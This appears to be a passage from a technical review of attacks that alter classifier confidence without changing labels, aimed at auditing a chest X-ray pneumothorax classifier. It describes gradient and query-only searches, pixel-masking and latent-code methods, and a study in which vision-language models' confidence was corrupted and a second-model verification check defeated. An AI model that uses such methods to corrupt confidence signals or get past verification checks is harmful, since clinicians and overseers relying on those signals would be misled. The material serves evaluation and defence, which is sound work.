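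Comparing a gradient search with a gradient-free one can reveal masked gradients but cannot rule them out. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared gradient searches with one that estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly altered images. The gradient search was stronger on every model type except one, and the study concludes that only this type had masked gradients. For the others, the evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because the score-based search used only 16 samples per estimate and may also be weak. No search can prove that a more damaging image does not exist. That requires a calculated bound, which *CalCErt* (2026) provides for the calibration error of medical image classifiers.

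### Results on photographs and traffic signs

Obadinma and colleagues published the fullest early study of searches that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. They tested a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, and one of German traffic signs. The L∞ budget was 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, which is larger than any budget in the pneumothorax specification. Their main results come from a query-only search adapted from Square Attack. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results for searches aimed at raising confidence.

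| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.881 | 0.935 |
| Mean confidence before | 0.916 | 0.882 |
| Mean confidence after query-only search | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Mean confidence after gradient search | 0.951 | 0.928 |
| ECE before | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| ECE after query-only search | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| ECE after gradient search | 0.072 | 0.045 |

The gradient search did clearly worse, although it had more information. Obadinma and colleagues blame the label check, which blocked the most effective updates. To get around this, they applied only a random part of each update. The search also had only ten steps, each of 5/255, and three were enough to reach the perturbation budget. A team that ran only the gradient search would have estimated the ResNet's mean confidence under small changes at 0.951, although 0.996 was achievable.

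The ResNet's averages imply that many of its errors became confident. Its mean confidence after the search was 0.996, so at most 4% of the images can have had confidence below 0.90, since each of those falls short of 1 by more than 0.10. About 12% of the predictions were wrong, so at least 8% of all the images, or about two thirds of the errors, were false-confidence events.

The ViT's ECE fell because most of its predictions were right and it had been underconfident before the search. If every prediction had a confidence of 1, the ECE would equal the error rate, which is 0.065 for this network. An accurate network can therefore have a low ECE even when its confidence carries no information.

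An invented case with the same accuracy and nearly the same averages shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 films and gets 935 right, all with a confidence of 0.90, and 65 wrong, all with a confidence of 0.62. A physician who reviews every film below 0.80 sees all 65 errors. The ECE is 0.134, because confidence is too low on the right answers and too high on the wrong ones. Now suppose a search raises the confidence on every film to 0.974. The ECE falls to 0.039, but the physician sees none of the errors, and the number of false-confidence events rises from 0 to 65. A probe report should therefore give the number of false-confidence events before and after the search, with the ECE as a secondary figure at most.

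The pattern was similar on traffic signs. Mean confidence rose from 0.980 to 0.998 for the ResNet and from 0.922 to 0.976 for the ViT. The ECE rose for the ResNet and fell for the ViT.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in every comparison. On CIFAR-100 images with a starting confidence of about 0.90, raising confidence by about ten percentage points took four times as many queries as lowering it by a similar amount for the ResNet, and 44 times as many for the ViT. The shape of the probability scale explains part of this difference. For a single sigmoid output, the rise needs about three times as large a change in the logit as the drop, which is too small a difference to account for the ViT's result.

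Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, conclude that overconfidence is easier to produce than underconfidence, but their search for overconfidence was allowed to change the label. In a clinic, raised confidence can cause a case to skip review, whereas lowered confidence mainly takes up reviewers' time.

Obadinma and colleagues also trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the rarest class had between a tenth and a hundredth as many images as the most common. Both kinds of network were worse calibrated after the search when the classes were more uneven. Medical image collections are often more uneven than this, but the effect may not be the same size in them.

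### Detectors and heatmaps

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors, which are programs trained to tell altered images from originals. On CIFAR-100, the detectors had AUCs of 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00 against the standard Square Attack, which changes labels. When the search only raised confidence, the AUCs fell to 0.64, 0.78 and 0.52. Images from the gradient search were easier to detect, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.97 and 0.94. Ma and colleagues reported near-perfect detection on medical images, but their alterations changed the labels, so the result may not extend to alterations that leave the label alone. In the pneumothorax specification, a normal kernel density is therefore no reason to dismiss an altered film.

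The ResNet's Grad-CAM heatmaps were no help either, because they barely changed even on images where confidence had shifted by at least ten percentage points. They changed least when confidence had risen. Obadinma and colleagues suspect that the shift in confidence happens mainly in the final classification layer. This is possible, but the evidence is a visual comparison of a few examples. Software also commonly rescales each Grad-CAM map to its own maximum, which would hide a uniform strengthening of all the features. Whatever the cause, the map a radiologist sees for a film with inflated confidence may look just like the original map.

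### Making wrong answers outrank right ones

Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier published a simpler and in some ways more damaging search. It computes the sign of the confidence gradient once, then moves the image in the direction that lowers confidence if the prediction is right, or raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the search halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image.

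Galil and El-Yaniv applied the method to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels, almost all of the most confident 20% of one network's predictions were wrong. They also averaged the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible acceptance threshold. This average rose from 0.069 to 0.553, close to the value of about 0.558 it would have reached if every wrong prediction had received higher confidence than every correct one.

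The search is so efficient because it only needs to change how the predictions rank by confidence. A wrong answer at 0.60 does harm as soon as the right answers around it drop to 0.55. This matters where a department reads films in order of confidence or lets software handle a fixed share of them. With a fixed threshold such as 0.90, the wrong answer still has to reach that threshold.

These results are not a forecast of what would happen in clinical use, for two reasons. First, the search requires knowing which predictions are right. An auditor with labelled films knows this, but a scanner fault or change of protocol would not alter images according to whether the classifier was right. Second, the average change was only about two thirds of a grey level, so rounding to whole levels might undo some of the effect.

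Galil and El-Yaniv also tested networks whose gradients they could not compute, using the gradients of ten other networks instead. With the same budget, the average error rate for the same network rose from 0.069 to 0.185. A hospital without access to a product's weights could try this with substitute networks, but a poor result would be weak evidence about the product. Averaging the outputs of five networks reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

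Obadinma and colleagues later combined their own searches in the same way and called the result a maximum miscalibration attack. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing the labels. The increase comes from an accurate network becoming less confident in its right answers while its confidence in its wrong answers stays the same or rises, rather than from any detail of the photographs.

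### A gradient study on CT images

The study by Balli and colleagues is closer to medical imaging, though it used a test object instead of patients. The object contained cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide that differed only slightly in density from their surroundings. Human observers scored each image from 0 (no cylinder present) to 3 (certainly present), and the network learned to reproduce their scores. Its output is a sigmoid value between 0 and 1, which software then converts to one of the four scores. The output therefore estimates how certain an observer would be that a cylinder is present, which is different from the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted label.

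A single step along the sign of the gradient, small enough to be imperceptible, changed the score in up to about 75% of the images. The search could move the score in either direction, and Balli and colleagues do not separate the images in which a cylinder became "certainly present" from those in which it disappeared. Only rises in the score without new evidence would count as overconfidence. The study does show that a network trained on CT images to express certainty can be very sensitive to changes that people do not see.

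They also searched iteratively for the smallest sufficient change, measured by L2. This search succeeded on 52% of the images, and training on altered images cut this to 7%. The 52% is suspiciously low, because an iterative search with no fixed limit on size should do at least as well as one bounded step. The search probably got stuck on the remaining images, perhaps because it used artificial logits derived from the four score ranges. If so, part of the fall to 7% could come from the search getting stuck more often rather than the network becoming more robust. A query-only search on the retrained network would help to check this.

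### Confidence in an unchanged answer

Later studies extend these searches beyond image classifiers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the searches of Obadinma and colleagues to networks that classify graph nodes, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the confidence that language models express in words.

The most thorough recent test used vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked four of these models questions about everyday photographs. For each model and each of three question sets, they chose 500 questions the model answered correctly and 500 it answered wrongly. They then searched for image changes of up to 8/255 that would shift the model's confidence without altering a single character of its answer. Finally, they saved each image in 8 bits, had the model answer again,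 and rejected the image if the answer had changed at all.

They measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and small models trained on the network's internal activations. Before the search, these measures typically separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards, the models were generally more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The AUC was below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of measure, model and question set, and the median was never above 0.09.

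Even when the answer is fixed, the probabilities of all the other possible words can change. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore also kept the whole distribution of next words close to the original, and 62% of the effect remained. They conclude that confidence is a separate signal that someone can corrupt without changing the answer.

Another version of the search used no labels showing which answers were right. It lowered confidence that started high and raised confidence that started low. For the two measures that could be tested fairly, the AUC still fell below 0.5 in all 12 combinations of model and question set, to between 0.26 and 0.46. This effect was weaker than in the first version, which used labels.

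Raising confidence matters in practice when confidence is used to decide which answers to accept. The researchers set a threshold that accepted 10% of the wrong answers on the original images. After the search, the same threshold accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On one set of questions, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182. Checking the answers with a second, independently trained model helped only when the search had no access to that model. When the search had full access to the second model's gradients, this check failed as completely as the others had.

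## Removing the evidence while confidence stays high

A search can also make large changes to a film while trying to keep the classifier's confidence the same, the reverse of the searches described so far. Suppose the pneumothorax classifier returns 0.95 for a film with a collapsed lung, and still returns 0.95 after someone blacks out both lungs and the space around them. No radiologist could find a pneumothorax in the second film, so nothing in it justifies that confidence.

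### Finding the few pixels that suffice

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for the smallest part of an image that keeps a classifier confident. A sufficient input subset, or SIS, is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability of the predicted class c, τ is a threshold such as 0.90, and x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked (replaced with a neutral value). Carter and colleagues use the average over all images as the neutral value. They use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

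Nobody can try every combination of pixels, so the method removes them greedily:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least.
3. Repeat until the whole image is masked, keeping a list of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ.

The procedure is easier to follow with regions instead of pixels. Suppose the fictional film's logit of 0.85 is the sum of a baseline and a contribution from each region. The baseline is the logit of a fully masked film, −1.00. The letter in the corner that marks the patient's left side adds 1.90, the shoulders add 0.40 and the heart adds 0.10. The left lung subtracts 0.20 and the right lung subtracts 0.35.

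| Masked so far | Logit | Probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Right lung | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Both lungs | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Lungs and heart | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Everything but the corner letter | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Everything | −1.00 | 0.27 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the SIS is the corner letter. The classifier assigns a slightly higher probability of pneumothorax to the letter alone than to the whole film, because the procedure has removed the lungs, which counted against that diagnosis.

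This is very slow on real images. With p pixels, the first round takes p runs of the classifier, the next takes p − 1, and the total is about p²/2, or 5.2 billion runs for a 320 × 320 film. Carter and colleagues therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS, which replaces the trial masking with a gradient. They write the masked image as x ⊙ (1 − M), where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and M is 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one. One backward pass gives the derivative of the confidence with respect to each entry of M, which estimates how masking that pixel would change the confidence. The method masks the k pixels with the highest derivatives, recomputes the gradient and repeats, so it needs about p/k gradient evaluations, or 1,024 for the same film with k = 100.

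The ordering is only approximate, because a derivative describes a tiny change, whereas masking removes the pixel completely, and 100 pixels masked together may interact. But the last step runs the classifier on the pixels that remain, so every subset the method returns is sufficient, and a tiny one is solid evidence of overconfidence. Errors in the gradient can make the subset larger than necessary, so a large subset is only weak evidence that the classifier is not overconfident.

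### Confident predictions from 5% of an image

Carter and colleagues ran the exhaustive method on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have only 1,024 pixels. Three types of network needed on average between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels, or about 25, to stay at least 99% confident. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pixels that the method removed last, accuracy hardly changed. One ResNet20 scored 92.5% both on the whole images and on these pixels alone. When the 5% was chosen at random, the networks did no better than guessing.

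Mean confidence in the predicted class was slightly higher on the remnants than on the whole images, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 for the three types of network. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overinterpretation. The small rise is less striking than the high confidence itself, because the procedure tends to discard evidence against the prediction, as it did with the lungs in the example.

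Four people tried to classify 100 of the masked images. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible and 68.2% with half visible. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on the originals.

Temperature scaling did not solve the problem. It raised the average subset size from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for one network and from 2.5% to 3.5% for another. For the third, the average rose to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence. Averaging several networks made the subsets larger, and so did training and testing with randomly deleted pixels.

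The size of the subset may also help detect errors. At every threshold, wrong predictions had smaller subsets than right ones, even though the networks were less confident in the wrong predictions. This is unexpected, because a prediction that starts with lower confidence should reach the threshold after fewer pixels are removed, leaving a larger subset.

With the gradient version on ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the image for 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, the remaining pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. With 10% of the pixels, Inception v3's accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.9%, but a ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. The effect seems to vary a good deal between networks, or the gradient ordering works better on some than on others.

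### Real signals or artefacts of masking

Carter and colleagues argue that the surviving pixels carry a valid statistical signal, present in both the training and test images. As evidence, they trained new networks on only the remaining 5% of pixels in each image, and these networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. If they are right, a classifier could rely on this signal, pass every test drawn from the same source and fail on images from elsewhere.

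This experiment is weaker than it looks because the original network also determined which pixels survived in the test images, always in favour of the class it had predicted. The pattern of surviving pixels may therefore reveal the prediction. The accuracies fit that explanation. A ResNet20 trained on whole images reached 92.5%, but one trained on remnants selected with a more accurate ResNet18 reached 94.9%, close to the ResNet18's own accuracy. Random pixels provide better evidence because no classifier selected them. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each image got 50 to 54% right, so sparse pixels carry some information, though much less than the main result implies.

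The subsets also transfer badly between networks. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, got 25.8% of them right, and the two other types of network got 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that networks can learn many different patterns that fit the same data. Alternatively, the masked images may be so unnatural that each network responds to them in its own arbitrary way.

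Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show how serious this objection is. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which the masked pictures resemble. The predictions changed quickly even when they masked the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image hidden, the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Training the network on images with half their patches missing reduced the problem.

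Masking artefacts alone can't explain the results on CIFAR-10, since accuracy was at chance when the remaining pixels were chosen at random. But backward selection searches a vast number of possible masks, and it may find one whose artefacts favour the original class. A small sufficient input subset proves that a classifier can be highly confident without recognisable evidence, but not that the same pixels produce its confidence on whole images.

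On ImageNet, the pixels clustered along the borders, and Carter and colleagues interpreted this as reliance on backgrounds. But part of the pattern could come from the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method also tended to select pixels near the edges, while the exhaustive method with random tie-breaking tended to select central ones for a ResNet20.

Vision transformers offer a way around the artificial fill, because one can simply leave out some of the image patches, called tokens, that they take as input. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its prediction, or moved to a related one, after losing large parts of the image. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a test for shortcuts. They remove each of 196 tokens in turn and record the fall in confidence, Δ_k, then compare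 tokens outside a box around the object with tokens inside it:

index = (mean Δ_k outside the box) / (mean Δ_k inside the box)

An index above 1 means that the surroundings matter more per token than the object. The method needs no gradients, but it can miss duplicated cues. If a chest drain covers five tokens and any one of them is enough to keep the confidence high, removing them one at a time will change almost nothing. A sufficient input subset would still reveal the drain.

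Tests of a pneumothorax classifier also need a blank-film control. Most films show no pneumothorax, so the classifier may return a confident "no pneumothorax" for a completely masked film. If it does, the empty set is a sufficient subset for every negative prediction, and the confidence reflects little more than how rare the disease is. Results for positive predictions are much easier to interpret if the blank film gets a low pneumothorax score.

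### Moving at right angles to the gradient

Level Set Traversal ends at an image that looks like an ordinary picture of a different class, whereas masking leaves one that is clearly not a real film. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, start from a source image, such as a goose, and move towards a target image, such as a terrier, while the classifier's confidence in "goose" stays high.

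At right angles to the gradient g, the output doesn't change at all to a first approximation. A film with 102,400 pixels has 102,399 independent directions of this kind, which leaves a great deal of room to alter the picture. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the difference between the target and the current image, Δ = x_target − x.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along the gradient: Δ⊥ = Δ − g (g·Δ) / ‖g‖².
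3. Move the image by a fraction η of Δ⊥.
4. Add a small bounded step that raises confidence, to make up for the curvature that the first approximation ignores.
5. Stop if confidence has dropped more than a set amount below that of the source image.

In a linear version of the pneumothorax classifier, a source film with a pneumothorax might have a logit of 3, and a target film without one a logit of −3. The search can make the source match the target except for a change along the weights that keeps the logit at 3. That change has to add 6 to the target's logit. If the absolute weights are all equal and add up to 300, as in the earlier example, the change is 0.02 per pixel, or about five grey levels. The final film looks like the normal target, but the classifier still gives it a pneumothorax probability of 0.95.

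One could reach a similar film by starting from the normal one and making small changes, as in the previous section. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also blended each source image with its final image in varying proportions, and found that confidence stayed high in all the blends. With images from standard searches for small changes, confidence fell to almost zero partway between the altered image and a real image of the class it was mistaken for. They conclude that regions of high confidence are connected and extend from a source image towards images of practically any other class.

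The experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five target images each. The table gives the typical difference between the final image and its target, and the average confidence in the source class. "Between three images" means that the confidence is averaged over blends of the source image and two final images.

| Network | Difference from target (grey levels, root mean square) | Confidence on source | Along the straight path | Between three images |
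|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, trained to resist small changes | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes stayed confident over a wider area than the ordinary ResNet-50, despite starting from lower confidence. This training can therefore improve a classifier's results under a small perturbation budget while making it less responsive to large changes. The transformers did not show the same clear pattern, and the resistant transformer's final images contained visible traces of the source images. Still, a developer who retrains a classifier after it fails a gradient probe should run both kinds of search again.

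These are all photographs. For chest X-rays, a team could use a film with a pneumothorax as the source and a film from a healthy patient as the target, then have radiologists read the final image. The intermediate blends matter less because they look like double exposures, which no scanner would produce.

### Why confidence need not fall far from the training data

One might expect a classifier to become less certain as images become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks the opposite happens. A ReLU is a simple operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Networks built from ReLUs, convolutions and ordinary pooling are piecewise linear. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number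 of regions, and within each region the logits are

z = Vx + a

with fixed V and a. The theorem takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. For every ε above 0, some α is large enough that the network assigns one of its classes a probability of at least 1 − ε. The only condition is that no region has two classes with identical rows in V, which would make their logits rise and fall together.

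The proof follows a straight line outwards, which crosses only finitely many boundaries and so eventually stays in a single region. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit increases its lead over the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. This happens whether or not the input contains evidence for the winning class. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent it, because the lead still grows without limit after being divided by a fixed number.

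If a film contributes 1.847 to the logit of a linear pneumothorax classifier and the constant term is −1, the logit is 0.847 and the probability is 0.70. Doubling every pixel value raises the logit to 2.694 and the probability to 0.94. Multiplying the original values by four raises the probability to 0.998.

The theorem's main limit is that those multiplied films are usually not valid images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a film whose brightest pixel is already 1 cannot be scaled up. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. It shows that nothing in the design of these networks forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but whether confidence is high on a particular unfamiliar film has to be tested.

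However, a software error can take a film outside the valid range. If a classifier expects values from 0 to 1 and the hospital's system sends values from 0 to 255, every pixel is 255 times too large. In the linear example, the logit would be about 470, and the program would report a pneumothorax with complete certainty. An automatic check of the input range prevents this and takes almost no effort.

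The design of the network also matters. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately and is common in transformers, keeps the logits bounded. Bounded logits can still be large enough for a confidence of 0.99. Batch normalisation, used in the DenseNet-121 networks common in chest X-ray research, does not bound them. Rashid and colleagues add an extra "none of these" class whose logit grows with the square of the features and eventually exceeds the others. They prove that this prevents confidence in the original classes from approaching certainty far from the training data.

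Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low confidence on noise images. Training on noise alone still left highly confident predictions close to those images, so they ran a gradient search around each noise image during training and lowered the confidence at the most confident point it found. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, while test error on the original task stayed about the same.

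### Hiding the lungs or the lesion

The medical versions of these tests are simpler and use no gradients. Researchers hide the part of the image where the disease should be visible and measure how well a network still performs.

Training a new network on masked images shows whether the dataset contains clues outside the hidden region. To see how an already trained classifier behaves, researchers can run it on masked images instead, but masking artefacts can distort the result.

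Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used both designs on 93,203 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on whole films, films without the lungs and films with only the lungs, and drew the mask either along the lung outline or as a box. Networks trained with a box covering the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so these factors alone probably don't explain the result.

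For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole films did better on films without lungs than on films with only lungs. For pneumonia and two others, the AUC with only the precisely outlined lungs was around 0.5 or lower. This is alarming, but the comparison is unfair because keeping only the lungs removes much more of the picture than cutting them out does. It also removes the space around the lungs, where fluid collects. When the researchers kept a box around the lungs instead, performance improved markedly.

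Sourget and colleagues also had a radiology resident with five years' experience read masked films. With the lungs masked out, the resident identified two of 35 findings, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were therefore using information that the resident either could not see or would not have considered evidence. Such information may not be useful at another hospital. On X-rays from the NIH, networks trained on films without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, although part of the drop may have occurred because the NIH films were unmasked.

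Skin images gave a similar result. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) blacked out the lesion, then covered its outline with a box, and finally enlarged the box to about 70% of the image to hide the lesion's size. They trained a new network at each stage. Even the last one distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions with an AUC above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on a standard test. Entirely black images gave 0.50, which is chance level. The comparison with dermatologists is shaky because they had read a different set of images. A standard checklist scored 0.917 on one of the study's two collections, which suggests that its cases were unusually clear. The comparison with 0.50 still shows that the area around the lesion contained information about the diagnosis.

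Surroundings can also contain real evidence. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) found that removing all the background made classification of skin lesions significantly worse, and cites earlier work in which the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it was a useful feature. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (2021), Hemelings, Elen and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs without the head of the optic nerve, where doctors mainly look for glaucoma. The networks still reached an AUC of 0.88, against 0.94 with whole images. The researchers interpret this as evidence of disease elsewhere in the retina. That is plausible, since glaucoma damages nerve fibres that spread across the retina, but masking alone cannot distinguish a real sign from a shortcut.

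A good result can also mislead. On a smaller set of retinal photographs, Sourget and colleagues got the pattern one would hope for, with an AUC of 0.78 when only the optic disc was visible and 0.58 or 0.44 when it was hidden. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, so the region assumed to be free of shortcuts contained one.

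Other shortcuts cover the whole film. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports that hiding everything outside the lungs made no difference to networks trained on one popular COVID-19 collection. It attributes the bias to overall differences in contrast and noise between sources. After masking, one ResNet50 found 87% of the positive films in that collection but only 64% in another.

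Changing the mask in stages gives more information than a single comparison. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* starts with only the lungs and gradually adds background. If the background contains no clues to the diagnosis, accuracy should not rise. The reverse sequence starts with the whole X-ray and gradually removes the lungs.

None of these AUCs measures overconfidence, because an AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the films. For the pneumothorax classifier, the team should record the predicted probabilities. It could hide the lungs and the space around them with a box in the 200 films with a pneumothorax, then count how many still score 0.90 or more. Repeating the test with black, grey and blurred fill would show how much the result depends on the mask, and placing a box of the same size elsewhere would serve as a control. The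 films with drains need a separate count, because part of the tube often lies outside the box.

### Stated confidence without the image

Multimodal language models, which accept both text and images, can state their confidence as a number. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, tested six of them on 58 images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign. Each model classified every case five times from the stained image, five times from a black-and-white map of some of the cell nuclei, and five times from both together. When the map replaced the image, colour, texture and most of the tissue structure were gone. The study used no gradients.

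| | Stained image | Map of nuclei only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.4% | 49.6% |
| Mean stated confidence (0 to 100) | 79.8 | 67.6 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | +5.6 | −0.8 |

With the maps, the models were right less often than the 55.2% they would have scored by always answering "benign", yet their mean confidence was still 67.6. Confidence fell by 12 points while accuracy fell by 20, and it no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy dropped from 99.3% to 50.3%.

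Results varied widely between models. One called every stained image malignant by majority vote, and mean confidence on the maps ranged from 55 to 81. The prompt also forced a choice between malignant and benign, so a model could express doubt only through its confidence score or by giving "uncertain guess" as its reason. The images had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated accuracy on the originals. A confidence score that a model states is also different from a probability that a classifier computes. Still, an average confidence of 67.6 is far too high for answers that were wrong half the time.

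Removing the image altogether is the extreme case. Asadi (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading multimodal models readily described images they had not been given, including signs of disease. One model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without seeing any of the X-rays, so a high score on that test is not evidence that a model can read X-rays. Performance fell markedly when models were told that they had no image and should guess. A blank-image control for these models should therefore use the same prompt as the real test.

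## Searching among realistic images with generative models

A generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in a collection, lets a search move among images that look like real films. By contrast, hospitals don't take films with the lungs blacked out, and scanners are unlikely to produce the pixel-by-pixel patterns that a gradient search finds. When the search uses a generative model, radiologists can often name what changed, such as a wider heart or an added tube. However, the model may add signs of real disease, in which case the classifier should become more confident.

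### From pixels to a latent code

The simplest suitable model is an autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder E condenses an image x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code z = E(x), and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. The code is too short to record every pixel separately, so changing one number in it changes many pixels together.

A search over the code uses the chain rule to pass the classifier's gradient back through the decoder:

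∂f(D(z))/∂z_j = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) × (∂x_i/∂z_j)

Here f is the classifier's output, the sum runs over the pixels, and the last factor is the rate at which pixel i changes with the jth number in the code. Suppose one number brightens a strip of 1,000 pixels along the edge of the lung. In the linear pneumothorax classifier, each pixel's weight has a magnitude of about 0.003. If all the weights in the strip are positive, brightening it by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.3. If their signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the logit typically changes by about 0.009. A pixel search could still raise the logit by brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights, but the decoder can only brighten or darken the strip as a whole.

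This also means that the search will miss any cue the decoder cannot draw. A classifier that responds to fine scanner noise could pass.

### Latent Shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, follow the gradient along one straight line through the latent code:

z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

The method works as follows:

1. Encode the film to get z.
2. Decode z, run the classifier on the reconstructed film, and compute the gradient of its output with respect to the code.
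3. Add λ times the gradient to the code. A positive λ should raise the prediction and a negative one should lower it.
4. Decode the codes for a range of λ values and play the resulting images as a short video.
5. Look for whatever grows as the prediction rises.

The autoencoder does not have to be trained jointly with the classifier, so a team can apply the method to any existing classifier whose weights it has. Cohen and colleagues chose λ so that the prediction fell by 30% at one end of the video and rose by 5% at the other, because diseases looked clearest when the method removed them. A probe for overconfidence mostly needs to raise the prediction, and they report less about that direction.

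With long codes, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With shorter codes, the heart visibly grew or shrank, but the shortest codes lost small structures such as the ribs. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers.

Passing a film through the autoencoder also changes the prediction before any search begins. Across three classifiers, it lowered the average prediction by 0.12 on films with the disease in question and by 0.04 on films without it. The effect of a shift should therefore be measured from the prediction for the reconstructed film. Suppose the fictional classifier returns 0.70 for the original film, 0.62 for its reconstruction and 0.80 after the shift. The shift has raised the probability by 0.18, rather than the 0.10 obtained by comparing with the original. The initial drop of 0.08 is also worth examining, because the autoencoder may have erased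 the cue that made the classifier overconfident.

### What two radiologists made of the videos

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the videos helped radiologists recognise wrong predictions. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 positive predictions on NIH films, 40 for each of six findings. Half were false positives according to the dataset's labels. The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three kinds of gradient heatmap and once with the video and its own heatmap. Both times they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5, and whether the model was using the correct feature.

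A later summary, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives results for individual findings. The table shows how much higher the confidence ratings were with the videos than with the heatmaps.

| | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 (p = 0.01) | +0.04 (p = 0.57) |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

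A useful explanation would raise trust in the true positives and lower it in the false ones. The videos slightly raised trust in the true positives and had no significant effect on trust in the false positives. The difference of 0.11 between the two groups is also uncertain. With standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06 and 240 ratings in each group, its standard error is about 0.09 if the ratings are independent. The videos may have just made the radiologists a little more trusting overall. The results for mass and atelectasis look better, but they are the best two of six and are based on only 40 ratings per cell.

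Some labels may also have been wrong, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The study compared videos only with heatmaps, so it cannot show whether a video is better than no explanation.

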